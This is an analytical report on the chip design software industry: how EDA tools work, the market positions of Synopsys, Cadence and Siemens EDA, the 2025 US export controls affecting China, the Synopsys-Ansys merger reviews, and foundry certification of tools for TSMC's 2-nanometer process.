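# Chip design software as a point of control: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA

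## What chip design software does and who sells it

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software, and some special hardware, that engineers use to design chips and check the designs before manufacture. Three companies sell most of it. Synopsys and Cadence are American. Siemens EDA belongs to the German industrial group Siemens but grew out of an American company, Mentor Graphics. Almost anyone who designs an advanced chip buys from at least one of the three, and large companies generally buy from more than one.

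In late May 2025 the US government told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA not to sell design software in China without its permission. It dropped the requirement in early July. The government had used the software as a point of control, which is an input that few can supply, many need and a government can order withheld. Each of these conditions can fail separately. China's Empyrean and the open-source project OpenROAD are attempts to add suppliers. Huawei has had to try to manage without American tools since losing access to them in 2019. Sellers can also disobey the government, as Cadence did when it sold illegally to a Chinese military university.

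### From written description to finished layout

AMD's MI455X, an AI processor, has 320 billion transistors spread over 12 pieces of silicon, according to *The EDA Primer*, a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026). A transistor is an electrical switch. A few transistors make a logic gate, which performs a simple operation, such as turning its output on when both its inputs are on. A processor does everything using enormous numbers of these gates. The MI455X's silicon is made on 2- and 3-nanometer nodes. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, identified by a nominal size.

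Engineers start designing such a chip by writing code, almost always in a language called SystemVerilog. The code describes what each register (a tiny memory) stores at every tick of the chip's clock and the arithmetic that produces the stored value. For a counter, the whole description might be that its value goes up by one at each tick and returns to zero when a reset signal arrives, with no mention of transistors. In most large designs, only 20–30% of the code is the company's own. The rest is licensed from outside in blocks, such as a processor core from Arm or a memory controller from Synopsys. The industry calls these blocks IP, for intellectual property, and they make a large difference to analysts' estimates of the market's size.

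Before going further, the team has to check that the code does what it should. This step, called verification, takes up to 70% of the effort in a project, according to Wong and colleagues. The main tool is a simulator, which runs the design in software on a set of test inputs. The team then compares the results with those of a reference model. Engineers define which inputs are legal, and the tool generates millions of random cases within those bounds. A formal verification tool instead takes in the code and a property it should have, such as that a handshake signal never stays on for more than three ticks, and produces either a proof or a counterexample. Formal tools run out of capacity on the wide, number-crunching parts of a chip, so teams use both formal verification and simulation.

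Simulation is slow, so companies buy emulators to test the whole chip and to start an operating system on it before it is made. Emulators are cabinets of hardware that take in the same code and mimic the finished chip, running perhaps a thousand times faster than a simulator on an ordinary processor. Synopsys builds its ZeBu emulators from FPGAs, which are chips whose logic the user can reprogram. Cadence designed its own chip for its Palladium emulators, and the newest model holds designs of up to 48 billion gates.

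Synthesis turns the code describing the chip into a netlist, a list of every gate and what connects to what. The tool takes in the code, limits on speed, area and power, and the foundry's cell library. A foundry is a company such as TSMC that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, and its cell library is a catalog of ready-drawn gates. An eight-bit counter, for example, becomes eight one-bit memories and a few dozen gates to do the adding. Even this counter can be built in many ways, some faster and some smaller. The library for TSMC's 2-nanometer process offers tens of thousands of cells, because each gate comes in several strengths and layouts. The tool tries thousands of variants. Because synthesis tools have bugs, a separate program called an equivalence checker then proves that the netlist computes the same thing as the code.

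Place and route turns the netlist into a physical layout, with a position for every gate and a path for every wire through as many as 19 layers of metal. It also uses the process design kit (PDK), the foundry's files on what its process can make and how the devices behave. The engineers first divide the area among the big blocks and plan the power supply. The tool then places the gates, builds the branching network that carries the clock signal, and routes the connections. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), a companion guide, estimates that this stage takes two to three months and dozens of passes.

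Sign-off is the last set of checks before manufacture. The tools check the layout using the foundry's rules and models, and list violations for the team to fix. Timing analysis checks whether every signal arrives within its clock cycle. On a 5-gigahertz chip a cycle lasts 0.2 nanoseconds, and the slowest path has to fit within it even when the silicon comes out slower than usual, the supply voltage sags or the chip runs hot. Engineers checked five to seven combinations of such conditions at 28 nanometers, and check 20 to 30 or more at 3 nanometers. Physical verification compares the layout with the foundry's geometric rules, which number more than 25,000 at 3 nanometers, and confirms that the wiring matches the connections in the netlist. Power analysis looks for spots where the voltage drops too far.

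The company then sends the foundry the finished layout as a file of shapes, layer by layer. This step is called tape-out, a name from the days of magnetic tape. The foundry makes masks from the file and has the first chips ready in roughly 8 to 12 weeks. Kundojjala and colleagues put the cost of a leading-edge set of masks at about $40 million. If an error forces a second attempt, they put the cost at $50–100 million and the delay at 6 to 12 months.

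People once did all this by hand. In the 1970s, technicians cut the layers of Intel's processors out of red film with knives. Placing 320 billion transistors at one a second would take one person about 10,000 years, though a larger staff and copying repeated blocks would shorten that. The harder problem is that the decisions interact. Moving a gate to shorten one wire lengthens others. A stronger gate fixes a late signal but draws more power, which lowers the voltage for nearby gates and slows them down. Every change has to satisfy the 25,000 rules and work at every combination of temperature and voltage. Software can recheck the layout after each change, which even a very large staff could not do.

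### The size of the market and the three suppliers' shares

The ESD Alliance (2026), an industry body to which suppliers report their revenue in confidence, counted $5.47 billion in sales for the fourth quarter of 2025. Its releases for the first three quarters add $15.75 billion, bringing the year's total to about $21.2 billion. Much of this revenue comes from things other than design software. In the second quarter of 2026, IP accounted for $2.2 billion of the $5.7 billion total, tools for designing and checking chips for about half, and circuit board design and services for the rest, according to EconoTimes' *Electronic System Design Revenue Rises 12.2% as Headcount Falls Year Over Year* (2026).

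This is why published market shares differ so much. TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025), a news item from the Taiwanese market research firm, gives Synopsys 32% of the market in 2024, Cadence 29% and Siemens EDA 13%, or 74% together. SemiAnalysis puts the three at over 85% in 2025. The totals differ because TrendForce and SemiAnalysis are measuring different things, not because the three companies gained eleven points in a year.

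TrendForce does not define its market, but its share figures suggest that it excludes IP. TrendForce's *New US EDA Software Ban May Affect China's Advanced IC Design* (2022) forecast EDA software sales of $13.6 billion for 2024. Synopsys took in about $6.1 billion in its fiscal 2024, which would be 45% of that total. Without the $1.9 billion that came from IP, its share would be 31%. The same calculation puts Cadence at about 30%. Both results are within a point of TrendForce's figures. The match could be partly luck, because the $13.6 billion was a forecast, but it is hard to get close to TrendForce's 32% for Synopsys with IP included.

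Kundojjala and colleagues do count IP, along with emulation hardware and simulation software. They credit Synopsys with $8 billion in 2025, Cadence with $5.3 billion and Siemens EDA with an estimated $2.2–2.5 billion. They round the total to $16 billion, out of $18 billion for the whole industry. The Synopsys figure includes Ansys, which it bought for $35 billion in July 2025. Ansys makes software for simulating heat, stress and fluid flow in engineered products of all kinds. TrendForce's shares are for the year before the purchase closed, when TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, described Ansys as the fourth-largest EDA firm.

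Ansys appears to account for most of the gap with TrendForce's 74%. Without it, Synopsys's revenue grew by only about 3% in fiscal 2025, to perhaps $6.3 billion. Using that figure instead of $8 billion gives the three companies 77–78% of the $18 billion market. This estimate is rough because Synopsys's fiscal year ends before the calendar year does and the $18 billion may include some Ansys revenue, although SemiAnalysis elsewhere treats simulation as a separate $10 billion market. With Ansys included, the three companies' $16 billion would be about 75% of the ESD Alliance's $21.2 billion. Three quarters is a fair estimate of their share, and anything much higher depends on whether Ansys counts as chip design software.

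Ansys also makes Synopsys's growth figures harder to interpret. In *Synopsys lifts 3QFY26 sales, raises full-year outlook*, Chang (2026) reported that the company's revenue rose 42.4% year on year to $2.48 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, and attributed the rise to the AI boom. A few months earlier, Kundojjala and colleagues had forecast growth of 36% for the full fiscal year, but only 7–8% without Ansys.

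### Which company leads at which step

A government that wants to withhold chip design software needs to know who supplies each step, because a design has to pass through all of them. Shares of total revenue don't show this. The percentages below are estimates by Kundojjala and colleagues, and outsiders have no good way to check them.

| Step | Leading tool | Estimated share | Main alternatives |
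|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Design Compiler (Synopsys) | 84–85% | Genus (Cadence) |
| Simulation | VCS (Synopsys) | 45–50% | Xcelium (Cadence), 40–45% |
| Emulation | Palladium (Cadence) | 55–60% | ZeBu (Synopsys), 35–40% |
| Timing sign-off | PrimeTime (Synopsys) | over 90% | Tempus (Cadence) |
| Physical verification | Calibre (Siemens EDA) | over 85% | IC Validator (Synopsys), Pegasus (Cadence) |
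| Analog layout | Virtuoso (Cadence) | no percentage; over 450 customers | no credible rival, in the analysts' view |

Analog circuits handle continuous signals, such as those from a radio or a sensor. Engineers still lay out most of these circuits by hand, in a tool such as Cadence's Virtuoso. Cadence's position in analog design may be so firm because engineers have spent forty years building their working habits around that one program.

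The two measures differ most clearly for Siemens EDA, which has about 13% of the revenue but, on this estimate, more than 85% of the market for a check that every layout must go through. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all expect a layout to pass Calibre before they will manufacture it. Other estimates of Calibre's share are lower. The Chinese business site 36Kr, cited in TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025), puts it at over 70%. Even at that level, a country that lost access to Siemens EDA alone would have a serious problem.

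Most rows of the table list a second supplier, and competition between Synopsys and Cadence gives customers some bargaining power. It does not protect a Chinese customer from a US government order, because the alternative to an American tool is nearly always another tool subject to US rules. Switching is slow even where it is allowed. A team that changes its synthesis tool has to repeat place and route, sign-off and physical verification, and Kundojjala and colleagues put the share of customers who stay with their core tools at 95% or more a year.

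The number of companies in this position is growing. Cadence now gets 45% of its demand from what it calls systems companies, up from 40% two years earlier. These are firms such as Google, Amazon and Tesla that design chips for their own products and data centers. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Cadence says chip design demand is broadening beyond AI* that Cadence, on its October 2026 earnings call, also pointed to space and finance firms that have begun designing their own chips. Cadence had reason to describe its market to investors as broad, but the trend fits the other evidence. The tools account for only roughly 9–12% of the semiconductor industry's spending on research and development, but hardly any of the rest would produce a chip without them.

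### Software licenses and export licenses

The word "license" has two unrelated meanings in this business, and news reports often use both in one paragraph.

A software license is the contract and key that let a customer run a tool, usually for a fixed term. The key is typically a small file from the supplier that lists the tools the customer may use, how many engineers may run them at once, and the date the permission ends. The tool checks for a valid key when it starts and won't run without one. Customers used to buy their copies outright and pay 15–20% of the price each year for updates. When money was short, many stopped paying for updates and kept using the old version. Between about 2005 and 2015, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, the suppliers moved their customers to fixed terms. They did this for financial reasons, but it also meant that a customer who stops paying, or whose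 payment the supplier can no longer accept, eventually loses the use of the tool.

An export license is government permission to send a controlled item abroad. The supplier has to apply for it, and it covers software and technical help as well as physical goods. In the United States the agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, which writes and enforces the export controls. It can impose a license requirement in several ways:

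- By item. Each product has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that determines which export rules apply to it. BIS can create or change a code so that one kind of software needs an export license for certain countries while the rest of a supplier's catalog stays free.
- By customer. The Entity List names foreign parties to which a supplier may not send controlled items without an export license. Huawei has been on it since 2019, and Empyrean since December 2024.
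- By letter. An "is informed" letter imposes an export license requirement on the company that receives it, without any change to the published rules. The notices of May 2025 were of this kind. Siemens received one as well, since the American rules apply to software of American origin whoever owns the company that sells it.

When the United States lifted the 2025 restrictions, the Commerce Department told Siemens that it no longer needed export licenses to do business in China. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that Synopsys and Cadence had begun restoring Chinese customers' access to their software. Synopsys expected this to take three business days.

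An export order therefore works through the software license. BIS cannot control a program already installed on a computer in Shanghai, but it can forbid the supplier to renew the license key. In 2022 TrendForce argued that stockpiling would not help Chinese buyers, because the software must connect to its developer for license updates before it can be used. In its view, the United States would keep effective control over copies China had already bought. This somewhat overstates how quickly an order takes effect, since an existing key normally works until it expires. A company with two years left on its contract may have two years to finish designs and look for substitutes, though without updates or support from the supplier. New customers and those whose contracts are about to expire are affected immediately.

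A supplier that withholds sales also loses revenue immediately. China brought Synopsys $989.5 million in fiscal 2024, about 16% of its revenue, and brought Cadence $550 million, or 12%.

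## The mergers that left three main suppliers

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA reached their present size largely by buying other companies. The biggest purchase so far, Synopsys's $35 billion takeover of Ansys, needed approval from regulators in several countries. China was the last to approve it, on July 14, 2025, twelve days after the US government lifted its restrictions on selling design software there. China's review had begun a year before those restrictions, so the timing of the approval does not by itself show that Beijing was holding the merger back as a bargaining chip.

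### How a crowded field shrank

In the early 1980s the leading companies were Daisy, Valid and Mentor Graphics, which sold engineers complete workstations for drawing and simulating circuits. Daisy and Valid built their own computers, while Mentor ran its programs on machines from Apollo, a computer maker. By the late 1980s Mentor's competitors had stopped building hardware. Cadence bought Valid in 1991. Daisy went bankrupt in 1990 after taking over a rival, and Intergraph bought what was left. Mentor bought Intergraph's design software subsidiary in 1999.

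Cadence was itself formed by a merger in 1988, when SDA Systems, which sold chip layout software, joined with ECAD, whose Dracula program checked layouts against the manufacturing rules. Dracula was the standard tool for that step until Mentor's Calibre displaced it in the 1990s, and Calibre still leads.

Mentor was the largest supplier of the late 1980s, with revenue of $380 million in 1989 and a profit of $44.8 million. Its managers then set out to rewrite every product from scratch, under the name Release 8.0. The work ran years late, as Kundojjala and colleagues recount, and Cadence overtook Mentor in the meantime. Mentor lost $61.6 million in a year and cut 15% of its staff. When Release 8.0 came out in 1992, it was slow and full of bugs.

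The failure of Mentor Graphics' Release 8.0 is weak evidence for the analysts' conclusion that no start-up can build a full set of tools from nothing. Magma, which started in 1997, wrote a new place-and-route system and won enough customers that Synopsys paid about $523 million for the company in 2012. Synopsys had begun with synthesis and acquired its own place-and-route software by buying Avant! in 2002, so the Magma deal also removed a competitor. Release 8.0 does help explain why established suppliers would rather buy new technology than write it, because a company that replaces all its tools at once gives every customer a reason to look at a competitor's.

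In June 2008 Cadence tried to buy Mentor, mostly with borrowed money. Mentor's board refused to negotiate, and Cadence could not raise the money during the financial crisis, so it withdrew the offer in August. If the bid had succeeded and regulators had let it stand, there would have been only two main suppliers, and one of them would now own both Virtuoso and Calibre. The investor Carl Icahn offered about $1.86 billion for Mentor in 2011, but it stayed independent until Siemens bought it for $4.5 billion in 2017. By then Mentor had itself bought at least fifteen companies.

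### What Ansys added to Synopsys

When Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked chip designers who their main software suppliers were, they often named Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens and Ansys, according to the CMA's *Anticipated Acquisition by Synopsys, Inc. of ANSYS, Inc* (2025).

Ansys got less than a third of its revenue from semiconductor and other high-tech customers, and much of the rest from makers of aircraft and cars. But its RedHawk product is a sign-off tool that checks whether enough power reaches every part of a chip. Synopsys already sold RedHawk as an add-on to its layout software, through a partnership that began in 2017.

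Synopsys wanted more than a partnership because of multi-die chips, which combine several pieces of silicon in one package, side by side or stacked. Stacked silicon traps heat, the package can warp or crack, and the connections between the pieces add electrical noise. An engineer who finds these problems at sign-off may have to redo months of layout, so customers want to run physical simulations early and repeatedly, inside the design tools. The two companies expected 40% of high-performance chip designs to be multi-die by 2028. An internal Synopsys document from February 2023, almost a year before the merger agreement, described this kind of analysis as something the company had to add quickly. The CMA thought the internal documents broadly supported the stated reasons for the deal.

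Synopsys's purchase of Ansys had a limited effect on export control, because Ansys was already an American company whose sales the US government could restrict. The merger did put the leading timing-check tool and an important power-check tool under one owner, so BIS can now stop sales of both with a single letter.

### What the American and European regulators required

The regulators found the same three overlaps. Synopsys and Ansys both sold optics software, for designing lenses and screens; photonics software, for devices that carry signals as light; and tools that estimate a chip's power use from its code, before synthesis. The companies told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that their combined worldwide share in optics software was 90–100%. Customers saw them as the only two choices, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Synopsys, Inc. and ANSYS, Inc.; Analysis of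 Agreement Containing Consent Orders* (2025).

To resolve regulators' objections to their merger, Synopsys and Ansys agreed to sell their overlapping products to Keysight, an American maker of electronic test equipment. Synopsys sold its optics and photonics software, and Ansys sold PowerArtist, a tool for analyzing power use early in chip design. The European Commission approved the merger on these terms in January 2025. MLex's *Synopsys-Ansys deal wins EU clearance with conditions* (2025) reported that the merger could not close until the Commission had approved the buyer. The FTC accepted its version of the terms on May 28, 2025, giving the companies ten days after closing to complete the sale and barring Synopsys from buying the products back for ten years. The next day, Synopsys received BIS's letter restricting sales to China.

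The American Economic Liberties Project's *FTC Greenlights $35B Semiconductor Mega-Merger with Weak Remedies, Echoing Obama-Bush Era Failures* (2025) objected that the FTC was allowing a merger it seemed to know was illegal in return for modest divestitures. The divestitures cover only products that both companies sold. They do not prevent Synopsys from bundling RedHawk with its own tools or making RedHawk work badly with Cadence's tools.

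The CMA looked into this possibility and judged it unlikely. A chip project uses between five and twenty software products, and large customers pick what they consider the best for each step, so they need tools from different suppliers to exchange data. Many of them said they would leave if Synopsys interfered with that exchange, and the CMA concluded that Synopsys would lose more than it gained by interfering. This argument depends on whether the threat to leave is believable, and customers of the main design tools hardly ever leave. The CMA may still be right, since a supplier that behaves well also keeps its customers, but nobody has seen the threat carried out on any scale.

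### China's review and the export order

China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), told Synopsys on May 14, 2024 that it had to seek approval for its merger with Ansys. The merger fell below the Chinese revenue thresholds for a mandatory filing, so SAMR used a discretionary power to require one. The law firm O'Melveny's *China's SAMR Tests Its 'Call In' Power in Synopsys/Ansys* (2024) describes this as the first published case of SAMR using that power on a merger of two foreign companies. Chinese competitors, customers and industry associations had reportedly urged SAMR to intervene. They raised concerns about bundling and compatibility, as the CMA later did, and about the risk that US export controls posed to their supply.

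The review was in its last stage when the export order arrived, and people close to it expected approval by the end of June 2025. In mid-June the Financial Times reported a delay, in a story that Nenni posted to SemiWiki, an industry forum (*China delays approval of $35bn US chip merger*). One of the newspaper's sources said the export order had complicated the approval. Another said SAMR had gone past its 180-day schedule because the deal was complex. Synopsys (2025) announced on June 30 that every jurisdiction except China had cleared the merger. BIS withdrew the restrictions on July 2, SAMR approved the merger on July 14, and the deal closed on July 17.

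The best evidence for political timing comes from another merger, Bunge's purchase of Viterra, a fellow grain trader. SAMR had paused its review for over eleven months. It restarted the review on June 6, 2025 and approved the deal on June 12, the same week that American and Chinese officials reached an agreement in London. According to Foster and Zhu (2025), in *China Is Clearing More Global Deals*, approvals have tended to follow talks between ministers since the first Trump administration.

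There is also a good deal of evidence against the idea that Beijing was holding the merger hostage:

- The delay was short. Approval came about two weeks later than people had expected before the export order.
- SAMR is slow with other deals too. It took 22 months over a merger of two Japanese air cargo businesses that it approved on June 30, and 12 months over Synopsys.
- Synopsys and Ansys had until January 15, 2026 to close under their agreement. A government that wanted the most from its hold on them would have waited until closer to that date.
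- A White House official linked looser technology controls to Chinese shipments of rare earths, which are metals that many industries need. Nobody in the Financial Times story said that the merger was part of the bargain.

SAMR probably had ordinary reasons for reviewing the merger, and the Chinese government probably had some influence over which week the decision came out. There is little sign that the wait changed American policy.

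China's conditions gave it more lasting leverage. The law firm Slaughter and May's *SAMR Issues Three Conditional Clearances after Year-long Hiatus* lists seven and mentions another that SAMR kept secret, consistent with the eight reported in Caixin Global's *China Approves Synopsys–Ansys Merger With Eight Conditions Amid Post-Sanctions Rebound* (2025). Two are the divestitures that other regulators had already required. The rest bind Synopsys for at least ten years. It must honor its contracts with Chinese customers and keep supplying them with design software on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. It may not tie or bundle the two companies' products, and it must keep them compatible with other suppliers' tools. It also may not refuse a customer's request to renew, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Set to Close $35 Billion Ansys Deal After China’s Nod* (2025).

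A new American export order could forbid the renewals that China requires Synopsys to accept. Synopsys would presumably obey the US government, and China could then punish it for breaking its commitments. SAMR has already opened a similar investigation into Nvidia, over promises it made in 2020 to get its purchase of the networking company Mellanox approved. That investigation moved to an in-depth stage around the time of US-China trade talks in September 2025.

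The Chinese review also delayed the American remedy. On the day the merger closed, the companies told FTC staff that they would miss the ten-day deadline for selling products to Keysight, because SAMR had not yet approved Keysight as the buyer. Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, accused them of bad faith. He wrote that they had promised the FTC they could get all the necessary approvals, and that nothing had forced them to close when they did. He would have supported seeking civil penalties. Synopsys (2025) announced the final approval for the sale on October 10, twelve weeks after the merger.

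### Why new suppliers rarely get in

The 50 to 100 largest customers usually buy tools through enterprise license agreements, which are multi-year contracts that cover a broad set of tools for one annual payment. The suppliers don't publish the terms, so Kundojjala and colleagues reconstructed them from company disclosures, earnings calls and interviews with customers.

If a start-up has a better tool for one step, the customer it approaches probably already has a competing tool, included at no visible extra cost in an agreement worth perhaps $50 million a year. The customer's finance department can't tell what that one tool costs or what the company would save by dropping it. The supplier tracks which engineers use which tools, so it knows what the customer can't do without. A customer that wants to leave altogether has to negotiate replacements for more than 20 tools.

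The analysts put annual customer retention above 99% for sign-off and analog tools. The agreements also contain escalators, clauses that raise the price by 3–7% a year. In the analysts' example, a customer who paid $10 million a year in 2020 renews at $12–14 million in 2025 without having added any engineers. Five years of escalators alone would bring $10 million to between $11.6 million and $14 million, so they could account for almost all of the increase, though the customer also gets newer tools.

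Customers negotiate by announcing that they are evaluating a competitor. The current supplier then offers 15–25% off, and they accept without finishing the evaluation, which doesn't help the competitor. By the end of fiscal 2025, Synopsys had signed contracts for $11.4 billion of future work, or 1.6 years' revenue, and Cadence for $7.8 billion, or about 1.5 years' revenue.

This seems to conflict with the CMA's finding that customers mix suppliers freely and care more about a tool's quality than about which other products come with it. Both can be true if customers choose carefully for the steps that matter most and take whatever the agreement includes for the others. That would be bad for start-ups, which often begin with a tool for one of the less important steps.

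When a start-up succeeds, one of the large suppliers often buys it. Synopsys bought seven design software businesses in the two years before the CMA's decision. In 2026 Siemens agreed to buy Breker, a small company whose software generates tests for chip designs, and Lauterbach, a German maker of debugging tools in business since 1979. Siemens has also bought Precision Innovations, which works on OpenROAD's open-source tools.

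These purchases have some benefits for competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argued in a statement on the Ansys case that investors fund start-ups partly because a larger company may buy them. He cited figures for 2018, when 799 venture-backed American companies were sold and only 85 went public. The prospect of a sale therefore probably leads to more design software start-ups, but it also makes it less likely that one of them will grow into a fourth full supplier.

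### How concentrated the market is

Competition agencies measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A market with ten equal companies has an index of 1,000, and a monopoly has an index of 10,000. Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, which the FTC kept in force in 2025, the US agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. The companies can try to rebut the presumption.

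Squaring TrendForce's 2024 shares for the three companies, 32%, 29% and 13%, gives 1,024 + 841 + 169, or about 2,030. The remaining 26% of the market adds at most about 126 points if no other company has more than 5%. The market was therefore above 1,800 before Synopsys bought Ansys, though it would have been below the 2,500 threshold that the agencies used until 2023.

The answer varies widely with the market chosen. The last three rows below use SemiAnalysis's revenue estimates for 2025. SemiAnalysis gives a range for Siemens EDA, so those rows use the middle of it, $2.35 billion.

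| Market | Synopsys | Cadence | Siemens EDA | Index for the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software, 2024 (TrendForce) | 32% | 29% | 13% | about 2,030 |
| Design software and IP, $18 billion, without Ansys | 35% | 29% | 13% | about 2,260 |
| The same $18 billion, with Ansys | 44% | 29% | 13% | about 3,000 |
| Design software, IP, simulation and systems software, $31 billion | 26% | 17% | 8% | about 1,000 |

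The figure of 3,000 is probably too high, because the $18 billion may leave out some of Ansys's revenue. Adding Ansys's contribution of roughly $1.7 billion to the market total lowers the index to about 2,500. The figure for the $31 billion market is too low, because it leaves out other simulation companies and Siemens's own simulation software. Even so, that market would look fairly competitive, unlike the $18 billion one.

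The regulators defined markets differently, by what a customer could switch to. A customer who needs a timing check can't use a simulator instead, so each kind of tool is a separate market. A merger raises the concentration index by twice the product of the two companies' shares, so the Ansys deal would have raised it by 4,000 to 5,000 points in optics software. In synthesis, where Synopsys has about 85%, the index was already above 7,000, but the merger didn't change it because Ansys had no synthesis tool. Merger review could therefore address the overlap in optics software without reducing the much more important concentration in synthesis, timing and physical verification.

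### Competition between Synopsys and Cadence

High concentration has not stopped the two largest suppliers from taking business from each other. Between 2015 and 2020, Cadence took 10 to 15 percentage points of market share from Synopsys with a new place-and-route tool, and Synopsys stopped the losses with a new product. Cadence won 10 customers for its full set of digital design tools in 2014 and 36 in 2024. More recently, Synopsys did not have its IP blocks ready in time for a new Intel manufacturing process, and some early designs went to Cadence. When AMD bought the chip company Xilinx in 2022, both suppliers cut their prices to win the combined contract.

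Synopsys spends 34% of its revenue on research and development, Cadence 30% and Siemens EDA an estimated 25–28%, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. Companies that felt safe from competition would have less reason to spend so much, although the three suppliers also have to update their tools for each new manufacturing process.

Yet both Synopsys and Cadence have become much more profitable. Synopsys's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, including research, rose from 14% in 2006 to 37% in 2024. Cadence made an operating loss in 2009 but had a margin of 42.5% in 2024. The two companies seem to compete hard over what their tools can do and rather less over price. This fits what customers told the CMA, since nearly all of them put technical quality among the most important reasons for choosing a tool.

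## Why a 2-nanometer design needs the foundry's approved tools

To design a chip for a particular factory, a team needs the foundry's files on its manufacturing process and licensed design tools that the foundry has tested with those files. These requirements greatly narrow the choice of tools for a team designing for N2, TSMC's 2-nanometer process. TSMC began volume production of N2 in 2025, according to the *Business Activities* chapter of its annual report. In 2026 Design & Reuse reported that customers had finished about 25 designs for 2-nanometer chips and were developing more than 70 others.

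### What the process design kit contains

The foundry collects its files in a process design kit and decides who gets one. Europractice, a service that helps European universities and small companies get chips made, warns that TSMC must approve access even to its 7-nanometer process, which is several generations old.

The N2 kit is confidential, but Europractice publishes a list of the tools it supports for older TSMC processes. The table shows the list for 16 nanometers, with a row added for cell libraries. The N2 kit is probably similar, since the same three suppliers announce N2 support for the same kinds of files.

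| Files in the kit | What they describe | Tools or formats |
|---|---|---|
| Device models | How each transistor, resistor and capacitor behaves at different voltages and temperatures | HSPICE (Synopsys), Spectre (Cadence), Eldo (Siemens EDA) |
| Symbols and adjustable device layouts | The parts that analog engineers draw with | iPDK, a TSMC format that several suppliers' tools can read |
| Rule-checking files | The foundry's geometric rules, written as code | Cadence, Siemens EDA, Synopsys |
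| Layout-comparison files | How to recognize devices and connections in a layout, to compare them with the netlist | Cadence, Siemens EDA, Synopsys |
| Extraction files | How to calculate the resistance and capacitance of the wires | Cadence, Siemens EDA, Synopsys |
| Place-and-route files | The metal layers and the rules for wiring them | Cadence, Siemens EDA, Synopsys |
| Cell libraries | The outline, connection points and speed of each ready-drawn gate | Mostly formats that all the main tools share |

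Even research kits depend on these suppliers. Arizona State University and Arm's research group made ASAP7, a free kit for an imaginary 7-nanometer process. Anyone can download it, but using all of it takes software from all three companies. SiliconCompiler's *Pre-Defined PDKs* lists the kit's contents, which include transistor models for Synopsys's HSPICE, a device library for Cadence's Virtuoso, and checking and extraction files for Siemens's Calibre.

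The rule-checking files are the hardest part of a kit to share between tools. The foundry describes its rules in a manual with words and drawings, and someone has to turn thousands of them into code, called a deck. Each checker reads its own language, such as SVRF for Calibre, according to SkyCAD EDA's *PDK & Verification*. Even an excellent new checker is therefore unusable until someone writes a deck for it and the foundry approves the result.

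TSMC tried to fix this by releasing shared formats for device data, rule checking, layout comparison and extraction at 65, 40 and 28 nanometers (TSMC, 2010). According to Tech Monitor, incompatible kits had been expensive for everyone, including TSMC, to develop and support. The device-data format, iPDK, is the only one of these formats that Europractice lists from 28 nanometers down to 7. It lists the rule-checking format only for 65 and 40 nanometers. Europractice's lists may not cover everything TSMC offers, but the shared format seems to have caught on for drawing devices and not for checking layouts. A single rule deck that any checker could read would have removed one of the biggest obstacles for new suppliers.

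### What gate-all-around transistors demand of the tools

N2 is TSMC's first process with gate-all-around transistors. In the previous design, the finFET, current flows through an upright fin with the gate on three sides. In N2 it flows through a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one, so it controls the current better. The United States has restricted exports of some software for designing such chips since 2022.

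The change affects some tools much more than others. A place-and-route tool works with whole cells. It needs to know a cell's outline, connection points and speed, and it mostly ignores the transistors inside. Four kinds of tool do have to look inside:

- Circuit simulators need new models of how the transistor behaves. They also have to account for self-heating, because material that conducts heat poorly surrounds the sheets.
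- Extraction tools have to calculate capacitance in the narrow gaps around and between the sheets. When Cadence announced certification for N2 in 2023, it highlighted a field solver, a program that calculates these effects from the three-dimensional shapes.
- Characterization tools simulate every cell in the library under many conditions to produce the speed figures that the other tools use. They inherit any error in the models.
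- Physical verification tools need new rules, and new instructions for recognizing a transistor in the layout.

Place and route gets harder because cells in the same block of a chip can differ in height. TSMC's NanoFlex scheme lets designers mix short cells, which save area and power, with tall cells, which are faster. The tool has to choose a height for each gate and still fit all the gates into rows. Samsung has its own scheme, called hypercells, which Synopsys (2025) described as a way to use cell space more efficiently.

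The next process, A16, keeps N2's transistor type and builds on its design rules, but moves the power wiring to the back of the chip. This leaves more room for signal wiring on the front, but also seems to make heat a bigger concern. TSMC certifies tools by category for each process, and its A16 list includes a thermal category that the lists for N2P (a later version of N2) and A14 (the generation after) lack.

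A supplier with a good finFET simulator can't adapt it for N2 on its own, because it needs measurements or models of the new transistors from a foundry that has made them.

### How a tool gets certified

TSMC's certification lists have 13 categories for A14 and 14 each for A16 and N2P. These include place and route, timing, power and rule checking, and circuit simulation. The lists don't include synthesis or simulation of a design's code, which come before layout, so Synopsys's dominance in synthesis can't come from TSMC's approval.

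Foundries and tool suppliers begin working together toward certification long before a process is ready. Kundojjala and colleagues write that foundries develop their kits with the suppliers 24 months before production. In April 2025, Synopsys (2025) and Siemens each said they had begun working with TSMC on its A14 process. In September, Cadence was preparing its tools although TSMC had not yet released the first A14 kit. By April 2026, Calibre was certified for A14, according to Siemens (2026), while Cadence said its work on the A14 kits was ongoing. TSMC planned to continue developing the process throughout 2026. An outside supplier that waited for the finished kit would start at least a year behind.

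The tool then has to produce or check real layouts. Siemens said that its place-and-route tool, Aprisa, went through a test of the full layout process for TSMC's 5- and 4-nanometer nodes. TSMC judged the tool by whether its layouts passed sign-off, which included rule checking, layout comparison, and timing, power and power-integrity checks.

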